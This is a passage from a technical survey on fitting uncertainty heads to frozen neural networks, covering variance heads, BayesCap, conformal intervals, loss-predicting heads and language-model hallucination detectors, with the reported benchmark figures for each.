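| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% | 1.4 times |

The filter was also slightly more accurate on both familiar datasets. Its NLL was the lowest of the three on CIFAR-10 but the highest on CIFAR-100, at 0.203 compared with 0.188 for the temperature-scaled probe and 0.193 for the variational layer. On CIFAR-100, then, its better detection came with worse probabilities on familiar images.

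The process noise seems important for detection. When the researchers averaged the validation NLL over five evaluations instead of two during tuning, the search returned the smallest allowed $q$, and the false-positive rate for CIFAR-10 and SVHN tripled. That would remove nearly all of the filter's advantage on this pair. An engineer who sees only validation NLL could easily make the same choice without noticing that detection had become worse.

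The filter can also be unstable. On Oxford Pets, about one in nine trials with the chosen batch size and number of update rounds failed because of invalid values, although all ten final runs succeeded. The shared covariance matrix for Huge takes about 3 megabytes, so memory is not a concern.

### Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet

Marković and colleagues also fine-tuned all of DINOv3-Huge on ImageNet for two epochs, with five runs per method. At each step, the optimiser updates the backbone using the current head, and the filter then updates the head using the features from the same batch. The last three rows are averages over four altered versions of ImageNet, including drawings, artistic renditions and newly collected photos.

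| Measure | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | Variational layer | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| NLL | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.374 |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.163 |
| Accuracy, altered images | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| NLL, altered images | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
| AUROC, altered images | 66.2 | 65.6 | 67.7 |

The final differences are small, but the filter matched the final accuracy, NLL and Brier score of the cross-entropy runs after 8.7 hours on average, while those runs took 17.4 hours. These results required reducing the process noise in proportion to the square of the number of training steps. If the process noise is far too large, the NLL starts to rise about halfway through training.

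They did not train a head on frozen features for ImageNet, so these results do not show how much fine-tuning gained over freezing. The results do show that more fine-tuning can make detection worse. On the artistic renditions, the AUROC peaked partway through training and then fell by 5.9 points for cross-entropy, 7.3 for the filter and 2.8 for the variational layer, even as accuracy held steady or improved. Because the AUROC fell for all three heads, the likely cause is the growing fit to ImageNet and not the Gaussian.

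### The objection to a Gaussian linear readout

Thompson and colleagues object that a Gaussian over a single linear layer can express only a few kinds of uncertainty. Its logits are always Gaussian, so they cannot be skewed or heavy-tailed. It can also express uncertainty only around linear boundaries in feature space, and they argue that it therefore cannot represent uncertainty properly where data are sparse.

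For example, suppose a regression model has one feature, $z$, plus a constant, with 50 training examples at $z = -1$, 50 at $z = +1$ and none in between. If the noise variance is 1 and the prior is flat, the variance of the prediction is $(1 + z^2)/100$. This is 0.02 at the training examples but only 0.01 at $z = 0$, so the model is most certain in the middle of the gap, where it has no data. This happens because the model fits a straight line, and the data at both ends also determine the line's value halfway between them. A frozen backbone can't learn features that avoid such gaps, although one that is still training could.

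Their alternative adds a layer of ReLU units with uncertain weights, followed by a linear layer with fixed weights. They compute the exact distribution of each output with characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of probability distributions. In a test on French motor insurance claims, where a few claims are extremely large, this method's median NLL was 0.115 lower than the variational last layer's. However, all the layers were trainable in that test. On frozen Wide ResNet features, the evidence for the objection is weaker.

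| Head on frozen features | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head with a hidden layer | 2.5% | 0.169 | 5.6% | 0.782 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.3% | 0.149 | 29.3% | 1.109 |
| Variational last layer | 1.9% | 0.154 | 5.4% | 0.818 |
| Uncertain ReLU layer | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.1% | 0.790 |

The uncertain ReLU layer had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100, but the ordinary head with the same architecture had a slightly lower NLL. On CIFAR-10, both Gaussian linear heads beat the uncertain ReLU layer on both measures. Skew and heavy tails probably matter less for classification, where softmax and averaging reduce the logits to a single probability vector, than for estimating the chance of a very large insurance claim. The table has no results for detecting unfamiliar images, where gaps in the data should matter most. The new method may do poorly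 there too, since Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores correlations between hidden units and that capturing them would be crucial for uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

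## Adding a variance output to a frozen regression network

A Gaussian over the last layer's weights describes how uncertain the predicted mean is, but not how noisy the target is. A variance head estimates that noise for each input. Training it together with the rest of the network can make the predicted mean less accurate, which is one reason to freeze the network first. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison et al., 2026) found that variance heads on frozen networks usually matched or beat joint training, provided the heads were trained on held-out data and used features from several layers.

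### How joint training can harm the mean

For a target $y$, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Leaving out a constant, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood and its gradients are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

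The gradient for the variance is zero when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared residual, $(y - \mu)^2$. The gradient for the mean is the residual divided by the variance, so an error has less influence on the mean where the predicted variance is high.

Suppose a network's distance estimates for three photos are wrong by 0.1, 0.5 and 2 metres, and its variances already match the squared residuals. The last three columns give the size of each photo's gradient with respect to the mean under three losses.

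| Residual | Variance | Squared error | Gaussian NLL | β-NLL with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 m | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With squared error, the worst estimate's gradient on the mean is 20 times as large as the best estimate's, but with the Gaussian NLL it is only one-twentieth as large. The network can therefore get stuck, because it raises the variance where it fits badly, and the high variance then removes most of the gradient that would improve the fit.

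*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) showed this on a sine wave with almost no noise. A network trained with squared error fitted the curve within 100,000 updates, but one trained with the NLL still fitted part of it badly after 10 million. The paper's remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error.

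When predicting how an object slides, the root mean squared error was 0.0192 with the NLL, 0.0068 with squared error and 0.0064 with β = 0.5. Training with the NLL had practically ignored some of the most important examples, those with physical interactions. Giving noisy examples less weight is reasonable, but the loss also does this to examples that the network fits poorly, because it cannot distinguish the two.

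Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, train the mean with squared error and stop the variance head's gradient before it reaches the shared layers, so the mean comes out exactly as it would without a variance head. In their tests on small public datasets, ordinary joint training raised the error on a ship propulsion dataset from 0.025 to 0.533 standard deviations of the target, but left the error on a red wine dataset at 0.769.

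Jordahn and colleagues saw little such damage in their larger networks. They suspect that engineers often stop training when the validation NLL is lowest, before the mean has converged. Early stopping cannot explain the sine wave result, because that network was trained for 10 million updates, but Seitzer and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to suffer less. For a large pretrained network, then, the stronger reasons to freeze the mean are probably to save compute and to keep the predictions unchanged.

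### Fitting the variance to a fixed mean

If the mean is frozen, training uses only the gradient for the variance. In the example, the head moves towards variances of 0.01, 0.25 and 4 if the three photos have sufficiently different features. If their features are identical, it moves towards the average squared residual, 1.42, for all three, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 metres.

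The variance head leaves the network's mean prediction unchanged, so it cannot correct errors in the mean. If the network places every glass door 2 metres too far away, subtracting 2 metres would fix the error, but the head can only predict a standard deviation of 2 metres around the wrong distance. The predicted variance also combines noise in the data with the network's mistakes, although authors commonly label all of it aleatoric.

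Another limit is that a Gaussian has only one peak. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) discusses targets with two peaks, such as how long people watch a video. If half the viewers leave immediately and half stay for ten minutes, the best Gaussian has a mean and standard deviation of five minutes, so its density is highest at a viewing time that nobody has. The paper replaces the Gaussian with a set of quantiles or a histogram.

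### Held-out data and earlier layers

A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, which leaves residuals near zero. Suppose its errors are 0.01 metres on training photos and 0.5 metres on new ones. A variance head fitted to the training photos would learn a variance of 0.0001, which is 2,500 times too small for new photos. A similar problem may explain why, on a housing dataset, Stirn and colleagues' method kept the mean intact but had an average log-likelihood of −17.4, far worse than the −0.97 from assuming a variance of 1 everywhere.

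Jordahn and colleagues therefore fit the variance on examples that were not used to train the mean. They fit a separate linear variance head to each layer and average the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean. Like the Dirichlet meta-model, their method uses several layers in case the last one lacks the necessary information. For example, if fog makes distance measurements noisier without changing their average, a network trained only to predict the average may not keep information about fog in its last layer.

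These heads were compared with four kinds of joint training on molecular properties, ages estimated from photos of faces, and two tabular datasets. For a fair comparison, each jointly trained variance was rescaled on the same held-out data. The frozen approach had the lowest negative log-likelihood on most of the molecular properties and on the face photos. For one molecular energy, it scored −3.46, compared with −2.98 for the best joint method. It did worse on California house prices (0.519 against 0.434) and on the polarisability of molecules (−1.04 against −1.40), where the frozen network's own predictions were also less accurate.

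Heads on middle layers generally did better than heads on the last layer. A small nonlinear head on the last layer could do as well, but only with well-chosen regularisation. For another molecular energy, training the head on just 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the training set's size, gave a better NLL than joint training.

The method also worked on UMA and AllScAIP, two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, for which joint retraining was impractical. With 10,000 held-out molecules, the averaged heads lowered the NLL from 0.29 with a constant variance to −1.36 for UMA, and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. But a single linear head that read all of UMA's layers at once had an NLL of 2.07, worse than the constant variance, and its results varied greatly between runs. Averaging the heads seems to matter as much as using more layers.

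### BayesCap

An earlier method needs only the frozen network's output. Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2022), in *BayesCap*, worked with networks that turn one image into another, for example by sharpening it. They trained a second network to take the finished image, reproduce it, and add two numbers per pixel, a scale $a$ and a shape $c$. These define a generalised Gaussian around the reproduced value $\tilde{y}$:

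$$p(y) = \frac{c}{2a\,\Gamma(1/c)}\, e^{-(|y - \tilde{y}|/a)^{c}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{a^2\,\Gamma(3/c)}{\Gamma(1/c)}.$$

A generalized Gaussian with a shape parameter of 2 is the ordinary Gaussian, and a smaller shape parameter gives heavier tails. With a shape parameter of 1, an error of more than four standard deviations has a probability of 0.35%, about 55 times as high as under a Gaussian. Heavy tails suit image restoration, where most pixels have small errors but a few have very large ones.

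The loss is the NLL of the true image plus a penalty on the squared difference between the reproduced image and the frozen network's output. The penalty's weight starts at 10 and shrinks during training, so BayesCap first learns to copy the output and then learns how large the errors are. The copy needs to be accurate because the variance describes errors around it. When Upadhyay and colleagues degraded the copy by adding noise, the calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.059.

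The BayesCap paper compares BayesCap on four tasks with networks trained from scratch to output both an image and its uncertainty. In the table, PSNR measures image quality in decibels, calibration error is the average gap between predicted variance and squared error, and correlation is between predicted uncertainty and error. Each pair lists the result for BayesCap first and for training from scratch second.

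| Task and test set | PSNR (higher is better) | Calibration error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging photos (Set5) | 29.40 / 27.83 | 0.014 / 0.035 | 0.47 / 0.28 |
| Removing motion blur (GoPro) | 29.55 / 26.16 | 0.038 / 0.076 | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| Filling in missing regions (Places365) | 18.34 / 17.24 | 0.011 / 0.059 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
| Converting one type of MRI scan to another (IXI) | 25.70 / 25.50 | 0.029 / 0.036 | 0.58 / 0.52 |

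BayesCap was better on every measure, but how much better may depend on the frozen network. The first three tasks used elaborate pretrained image generators, whose quality is hard to match when training from scratch. On the MRI task, where the frozen network was a standard U-Net, the differences were small. Dropout and repeated predictions on altered inputs did much worse on the photo-enlargement tests, with calibration errors of 0.33 to 0.83.

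BayesCap trained three to five times faster than the networks trained from scratch. With half the training data, its images scored 33% higher on structural similarity. The higher score is weak evidence about the quality of its uncertainty estimates, because BayesCap only has to copy an image the frozen network has already produced.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, Upadhyay and colleagues attached BayesCap to a depth-estimation network trained on German street scenes. BayesCap's mean uncertainty separated these scenes from Indian roads and general photos with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a distance between the frozen network's features.

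### What the output leaves out

BayesCap assigns the same uncertainty to any two inputs that produce the same output, even if one is sharp and the other is noisy. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the output retains enough information about the input. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) addresses this with a variance network that takes both the input and the output. Its loss measures errors around the frozen network's prediction, so the variance network doesn't need to learn to copy that prediction.

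On indoor depth estimation, their network's NLL was −2.33, compared with −1.17 for BayesCap and −1.72 for an ensemble of five networks. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.53, compared with 0.35 for BayesCap and 0.40 for the ensemble. The network needed only a tenth of the training images, but it was as large as the depth network and smaller versions did worse, so it is closer to a second model than to a small head.

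On mirror images of the indoor photos, the AUROC was 0.79 for their network, 0.70 for BayesCap and 0.97 for the ensemble. BayesCap therefore does not perform as well on every kind of unfamiliar image as it did on street scenes, where it scored 0.96. Adding blurred and recoloured photos to the fitting data improved both post-hoc methods considerably.

### When the features change under the head

*AffectFlow-DINO* (Bekhouche, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of fine-tuning the backbone after fitting an uncertainty head. The system uses features from the Small version of DINOv3 to predict, from a photo of a face, how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, which of eight expressions the face shows, and which of twelve facial movements are present.

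Ordinary heads give one answer for each photo, but another head, a rectified flow, gives a distribution. It starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible answer. Repeating this from 16 random starts gives 16 answers, whose average is the prediction and whose spread indicates the uncertainty. Unlike a Gaussian, this distribution can have several peaks. The scores below add up the results for the three kinds of prediction, and higher is better.

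| Backbone and flow head | Ordinary heads | Flow head | Flow head's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 0.802 | 0.826 | +0.024 |
| Fine-tuned backbone, flow head not retrained | 1.045 | 0.928 | −0.117 |
| Fine-tuned backbone, flow head retrained with it | 1.062 | 0.956 | −0.106 |
| The same, with twice the weight on the flow loss | 1.073 | 0.931 | −0.142 |

The flow head scored slightly better than the ordinary heads on frozen features but much worse than them after fine-tuning. Its score still rose from 0.826 to 0.928, perhaps because the low learning rate changed the features only moderately. Retraining the flow head closed little of the gap, and with the higher weight the gap grew. The backbone was still changing during this retraining, so a fairer test would freeze the fine-tuned backbone and then fit a new flow head to it. None of the reported configurations does this. The scores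 also measure only the average prediction, not whether the predicted spread is calibrated.

An uncertainty head is fitted to a specific set of features, so it needs to be refitted and its calibration rechecked after any change to the backbone, including LoRA. A variance head also needs refitting because fine-tuning changes the residuals it learned to predict.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

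A variance head does not guarantee how often the true value will fall within a given range. Conformal prediction adds such a guarantee by measuring a model's errors on separate calibration examples. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, combine it with a variance head and a last-layer Laplace approximation. For features $z$, their total variance is

$$v(x) = \sigma^2(x) + z^\top \Sigma z, \qquad \Sigma = \Bigl(\sum_n \frac{z_n z_n^\top}{\sigma^2(x_n)} + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

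The first term of $v(x)$ is the predicted noise, and the second is the uncertainty about the last layer's weights. Noisy training examples count for less in $\Sigma$. The interval then takes three steps:

1. For each calibration example, divide the absolute error by $\sqrt{v(x)}$ to get a score.
2. For 90% coverage with $n$ examples, sort the scores and take the one at position $0.9(n + 1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
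3. For a new input, report the interval $\mu(x) \pm q\sqrt{v(x)}$.

With 99 calibration examples, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $q$ is 1.8 and $\sqrt{v(x)}$ is 0.5 metres, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.9 metres. With fewer than nine examples, the position exceeds $n$, so the interval is infinite.

A new target then falls inside its interval with at least 90% probability, even if the errors are not Gaussian and the variance head is poor. This guarantee requires that the network and the score formula be fixed before calibration, and that the calibration examples and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Moving a camera from sunny streets to snowy ones after calibration would break exchangeability.

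The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over all inputs. Coverage of 95% on four-fifths of the inputs and 70% on the rest still averages 90%. A good $v(x)$ can make coverage more even across inputs, but this is not guaranteed.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on eight real datasets, using networks trained to predict the mean and variance together. Constant-width intervals were on average 16.8% wider than intervals scaled by the variance head alone. Adding the Laplace term made the scaled intervals only 1.3% narrower, with coverage still close to 90%. For the 20% of inputs with the fewest similar training examples, the term left the width almost unchanged and raised coverage by about half a percentage point. Most of the benefit therefore came from the variance head. The Laplace term cannot detect feature collapse, so a very unfamiliar input may still get a narrow interval.

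## A second head that predicts the model's own errors

A variance head predicts the squared error of a regression network, and the same idea works for any task that has a loss. The original output layer stays in use, and a second head on the same frozen network outputs one number per input, either the expected loss or the probability that the answer is wrong. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues trained such heads for large image networks in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024), and Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues trained them for language models in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025). Both kinds of head stayed useful on new data that resembled their training data, but on some less similar data they did no better than guessing or a score that needs no training.

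### Why the predictions cannot change

Call the original output layer $c$ and the second head $u$. For features $z = f(x)$, the network returns

$$\hat{y} = c(z), \qquad \hat{u} = u(z).$$

The weights of $u$ do not appear in $\hat{y}$, so the predicted classes and their probabilities stay the same for every input, even if the second head learns nothing useful. ETN also preserves the predicted class, but it changes the probabilities. However, a second head cannot correct an overconfident softmax. It helps only if someone acts on $\hat{u}$, for example by sending high-scoring cases to a person.

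If both parts train together, the second head's gradients can harm the predictions through the backbone. The remedy is the one that Stirn and colleagues used for variance heads, which is to stop those gradients before they reach the shared layers. With $\mathrm{sg}$ for an operation that passes a value forward but treats it as a constant in the gradient, the joint loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(y, c(z)) + \bigl(u(\mathrm{sg}(z)) - \mathrm{sg}(L_{\text{task}})\bigr)^2.$$

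Suppose a backbone weight has a gradient of 0.2 from the classification loss and −0.5 from the uncertainty loss. These sum to −0.3, so gradient descent would move the weight in the direction that increases the classification loss. Stopping the gradient at $z$ removes the −0.5 and leaves the gradient at 0.2.

Earlier loss-prediction code blocked only the gradient through the target. Kirchhof and colleagues found that the two tasks then damaged each other, which the code limited by stopping training early. With the extra stop-gradient, both heads converged. If the overall size of the gradient is clipped, a large gradient in $u$ could still shrink the classifier's updates. *RAGognizer* (2026) instead deliberately lets a detection head's gradients update a language model through LoRA, which gives up the guarantee that the head leaves the model unchanged.

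### What a loss predictor can add

When $u$ is trained with a squared-error loss, its best output is the average task loss over inputs with the same features. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe the expected loss at an input as the sum of the Bayes risk and the excess risk. The Bayes risk is the loss that would remain if the model predicted the true probabilities, and the excess risk is the additional loss from the model's mistakes. They identify the Bayes risk with aleatoric uncertainty and the excess risk with epistemic uncertainty.

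Suppose photos of a certain kind show a fox half the time and a dog half the time, but the network always assigns fox a probability of 0.9. Its expected cross-entropy is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.20. The true probabilities would give 0.69, so the excess risk is 0.51. An ideal loss predictor outputs 1.20 without separating the 0.69 from the 0.51.

The entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, which is only 0.33 in this example, already provides an estimate of its loss. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved that a second head can improve on this estimate only if the classifier fails multicalibration, meaning it is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that can be identified computationally. The photos in the example form such a group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) restates the result for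 a loss that counts only right and wrong answers. Any loss-predicting head should therefore be compared with the entropy of the original output.

### Ranking losses on ImageNet-21k

Kirchhof and colleagues used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The second head has two hidden layers of 512 units and is trained on the same dataset.

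Kirchhof and colleagues kept random crops and colour changes by running all the altered copies, about 92 million images, through the backbone in advance and caching the features. Training the head for ViT-Large then took 2 hours 26 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 18 days for the standard method. The shorter time does not include filling the cache, so caching saves the most time for someone who trains several heads on the same features.

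They also replaced the squared error with a ranking loss, so that the scores would not depend on the scale of one particular task loss. For two images with scores $u_1$ and $u_2$, it is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.1 - s\,(u_1 - u_2)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the first image has the higher classification loss and −1 otherwise. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed, which would reward the wrong order.) If the image with the higher loss scores 0.30 and the other 0.25, the order is right but the gap is too small, so the penalty is 0.05. Swapping the scores raises it to 0.15.

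A score of 0.30 therefore does not mean an expected loss of 0.30. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this because nobody can calibrate a score for a task that is still unknown. This head learns from losses that are probably too low, as does a variance head fitted to its network's own training data, but the order of those losses may be less affected.

### Results on twelve unseen datasets

The new datasets have their own classes, so the original classifier's errors can't be used to test the uncertainty score. Kirchhof and colleagues instead found each image's nearest neighbour in feature space and checked whether the two had the same class. Their measure, R-AUROC, is the uncertainty score's AUROC for detecting images whose neighbour has a different class. The table gives R-AUROC in percent for ViT-Base, next to the entropy of the original 21,000-class output.

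| Dataset | Second head | Entropy of the original output |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (used in training) | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 75.8 | 80.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9 | 71.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| Mean of all twelve unseen datasets | 65.2 | 64.8 |

The second head beat entropy on seven of the twelve unseen datasets, but their means are almost equal. The result of Gollakota and colleagues implies that a head that barely improves on entropy has found little miscalibration to exploit. The head's practical advantage is that it has roughly 0.66 million parameters, compared with 17 million in the original output layer, so someone who keeps the original layer anyway gains little from adding it.

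The head improved on earlier loss prediction. On three fine-grained datasets of birds, cars and products, protecting the backbone raised the share of correct nearest neighbours by 6.5 points. The R-AUROC rose by 2.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k added another 2.8 points, but the R-AUROC still reached only about 61. Changing the head's size made no clear difference, and training on artificially blended images made the results worse.

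Even an uncertainty score that ranks errors only modestly well can help with image search. On Oxford Pets, the nearest neighbour had the wrong breed for 22.8% of queries. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of queries in each class lowered this to 19.6%, while a perfect ranking could have lowered it to about 14%. Also removing the most uncertain images from the database lowered it to 16.3%.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

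The scores mostly track ambiguity. They rose when Kirchhof and colleagues blurred images, covered parts of them or added noise. They were also higher for ImageNet photos that human annotators had given several labels or none, with an AUROC of 70.1. This second test is valuable because the new labels weren't used in training.

By contrast, the AUROC for telling the pretraining images from those in unseen datasets was 50.3, which is chance. In theory, the expected loss includes an epistemic part, but the head was trained only on losses from familiar images, where that part is probably small. Kirchhof and colleagues consider the chance-level result an advantage, because if every image in a new dataset scored high for being unfamiliar, the difference between clear and blurred images would be hard to see.

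It also means that the head cannot warn a user that a dataset is too different. On house numbers, its scores were useless for finding errors, and a user could not have known this from the scores. The head may still respond to unfamiliar content, since ImageNet-21k probably covers much of what the unseen datasets show.

### A head that flags false claims

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it writes fluent but false statements. Shelmanov and colleagues trained a head, called UHead, to estimate the probability that each claim in a text is false:

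1. For each token, collect the attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. UHead uses the weights on the last two to five tokens, from every layer, plus the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens.
2. Add a marker to the tokens that belong to the claim.
3. Process the sequence with a small transformer of one or two layers.
4. Average the results over the claim's tokens and convert the average into a probability.

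The language model stays frozen, so the text it generates doesn't change. UHead adds about 5% to the running time, not counting the step that splits the text into claims.

Most earlier detectors read hidden states, the feature vectors inside the model. Shelmanov and colleagues tested them for UHead but left them out. On validation biographies, UHead's AUPR was 58.2% with hidden states alone, 61.7% with attention alone, and 64.2% with attention and probabilities. Adding hidden states to the best combination lowered it to 58.9%. They attribute this to overfitting, which is easy because hidden states contain a great deal about the topic. The architecture mattered less than the inputs, since an ordinary small network with the best inputs reached 62.6%.

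Each language model wrote 3,300 biographies of fairly well-known people. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then split the texts into claims and labeled each one as supported, unsupported or unknown. For Mistral 7B, this produced 68,241 claims, about 74% of them correct, and cost about $100. Heads were also trained for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and *Gaokerena* (2026) applies the method to a Persian medical model.

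### New topics, languages and tasks

The table gives the AUPR, in percent, for finding false claims. All the trained detectors were trained only on English biographies. The seven other topics include cities, films, books and historical events. Claim-conditioned probability needs no training labels. SAPLMA is a small network that takes hidden states as input, Factoscope also uses the ranking of candidate tokens across layers, and Lookback Lens is a linear model that uses how much attention goes to the prompt.

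| Method | Mistral, biographies | Mistral, mean of seven other topics | Gemma, English | Gemma, Russian | Gemma, Chinese | Gemma, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 29.1 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.7 | 22.6 | 15.2 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 49.6 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 49.3 | 43.9 | 30.6 |
| SAPLMA | 53.6 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 51.4 | 33.1 | 39.1 |
| Factoscope | 61.1 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
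| Lookback Lens | 55.7 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 57.6 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| UHead | 66.0 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 45.5 |

UHead's score fell from 66.0 to 44.3 on new topics, partly because false claims were about half as common there. It still beat every other method on six of the seven new topics. With Llama, it led on six of the eight topics overall. In Russian, its lead over Lookback Lens was well within the margin of error.

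These topics are fairly similar to biographies. Every prompt asks for a short encyclopaedic text about something famous, and the same pipeline extracts the claims. Also training on every other topic except the one under test raised the mean by less than a point, which suggests that more variety of this kind would help little.

Most of UHead's benefit disappeared on question answering, although the language model was the same. UHead scored 35.9 on science questions, compared with 31.4 for the best untrained measure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it led by only 42.0 to 40.8. On medical questions, it scored 55.5, slightly below the 56.1 from simply using the model's probability for its answer.

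### Errors that the labels missed

The same pipeline labels the training and test sets, so if GPT-4o accepts a false claim, the claim counts as true in both, and a head that copies GPT-4o's mistakes gets a better score. Shelmanov and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with manual ones on small samples. The labels agreed for 97% of 97 English claims but only 83% of 98 German ones. About 81% of the German claims were true, so marking every claim as true would have done almost as well. The German results therefore show agreement with GPT-4o more than detection of false claims.

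Image labels can cause a similar problem. If a dataset consistently gives one bird species the wrong name, a network that learns the wrong name has a low loss on photos of that species, and the second head learns to predict a low error for them.

Even a head trained on perfect labels would miss some errors, because its inputs may contain no sign of them. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that UHead cannot help when a model has learned misinformation and repeats it confidently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied errors that come from spurious correlations instead, using controlled experiments in which models learned associations such as that between surname and nationality. The models often made these errors with high confidence, and detectors based on either confidence or internal states had trouble finding them.

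### Whether error detectors transfer

Later studies test similar detectors, mostly simpler ones that read hidden states, under larger changes in the data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained several on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied documents. For Llama-2 7B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 79.5% on RAGTruth but 51.4% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

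Much of the original score came from differences between types of task. In RAGTruth, 86% of the texts that the model wrote from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the others. A rule that flags every text of that type, regardless of content, had an AUROC of 71.2%, slightly above the 70.4% reported for SAPLMA. Within a single type of task, the linear probe scored only 64% to 69%.

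*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found a similar gap for detectors based on individual neurons, with an AUROC of 78.3% within a subject area and 56.3% across areas. The problem also occurs outside language. *FoMo X* trained a head to predict how well a frozen outlier detector would perform on a dataset. The head worked on simulated data, but on real data its predictions were only noise.

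Probes transfer better between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school-level maths problems worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on trivia questions lost 5 to 16 points on other kinds of questions. *Grounding Probes* (2026) took probes trained on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, another hallucination dataset. The AUROC was 84% to 94% for question answering but 64% to 70% for summaries, even though RAGTruth also includes summaries.

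How well a detector transfers between languages depends on the model. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on English answers and tested them on Arabic ones. For Phi-4-mini, the AUROC was 78.0%, about the same as for a detector trained on Arabic. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, the AUROC fell from 78.9% to 43.3%, which is worse than guessing.

The choice of inputs matters too, but studies disagree about which are best. Alansari and colleagues found hidden states the most useful, the opposite of what Shelmanov and colleagues found. But Alansari and colleagues used only the similarity between hidden states at different layers, which probably contains less about the topic than the states themselves. *TriLens* (2026) uses the entropy of the word predictions that each layer would give. Its mean AUROC was 84.8% when transferred between four datasets,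 compared with 67.8% for SAPLMA.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, November 2026) changes the labels instead. It adds "True" or "False" after each answer and trains a probe to predict whether that word is right. If wrong answers tend to be longer, an ordinary probe can learn to measure length. In the new training set, a long wrong answer is as likely to be followed by "False", which is right, as by "True", which is wrong, so length alone doesn't help predict the label.

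They trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on HaluEval and PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Right or wrong | 76.9 | 65.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Balanced | 75.9 | 74.5 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Right or wrong | 75.2 | 69.4 | 64.2 |
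| Llama 3.2 3B | Balanced | 68.7 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Right or wrong | 61.5 | 60.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Balanced | 73.2 | 67.8 | 57.3 |

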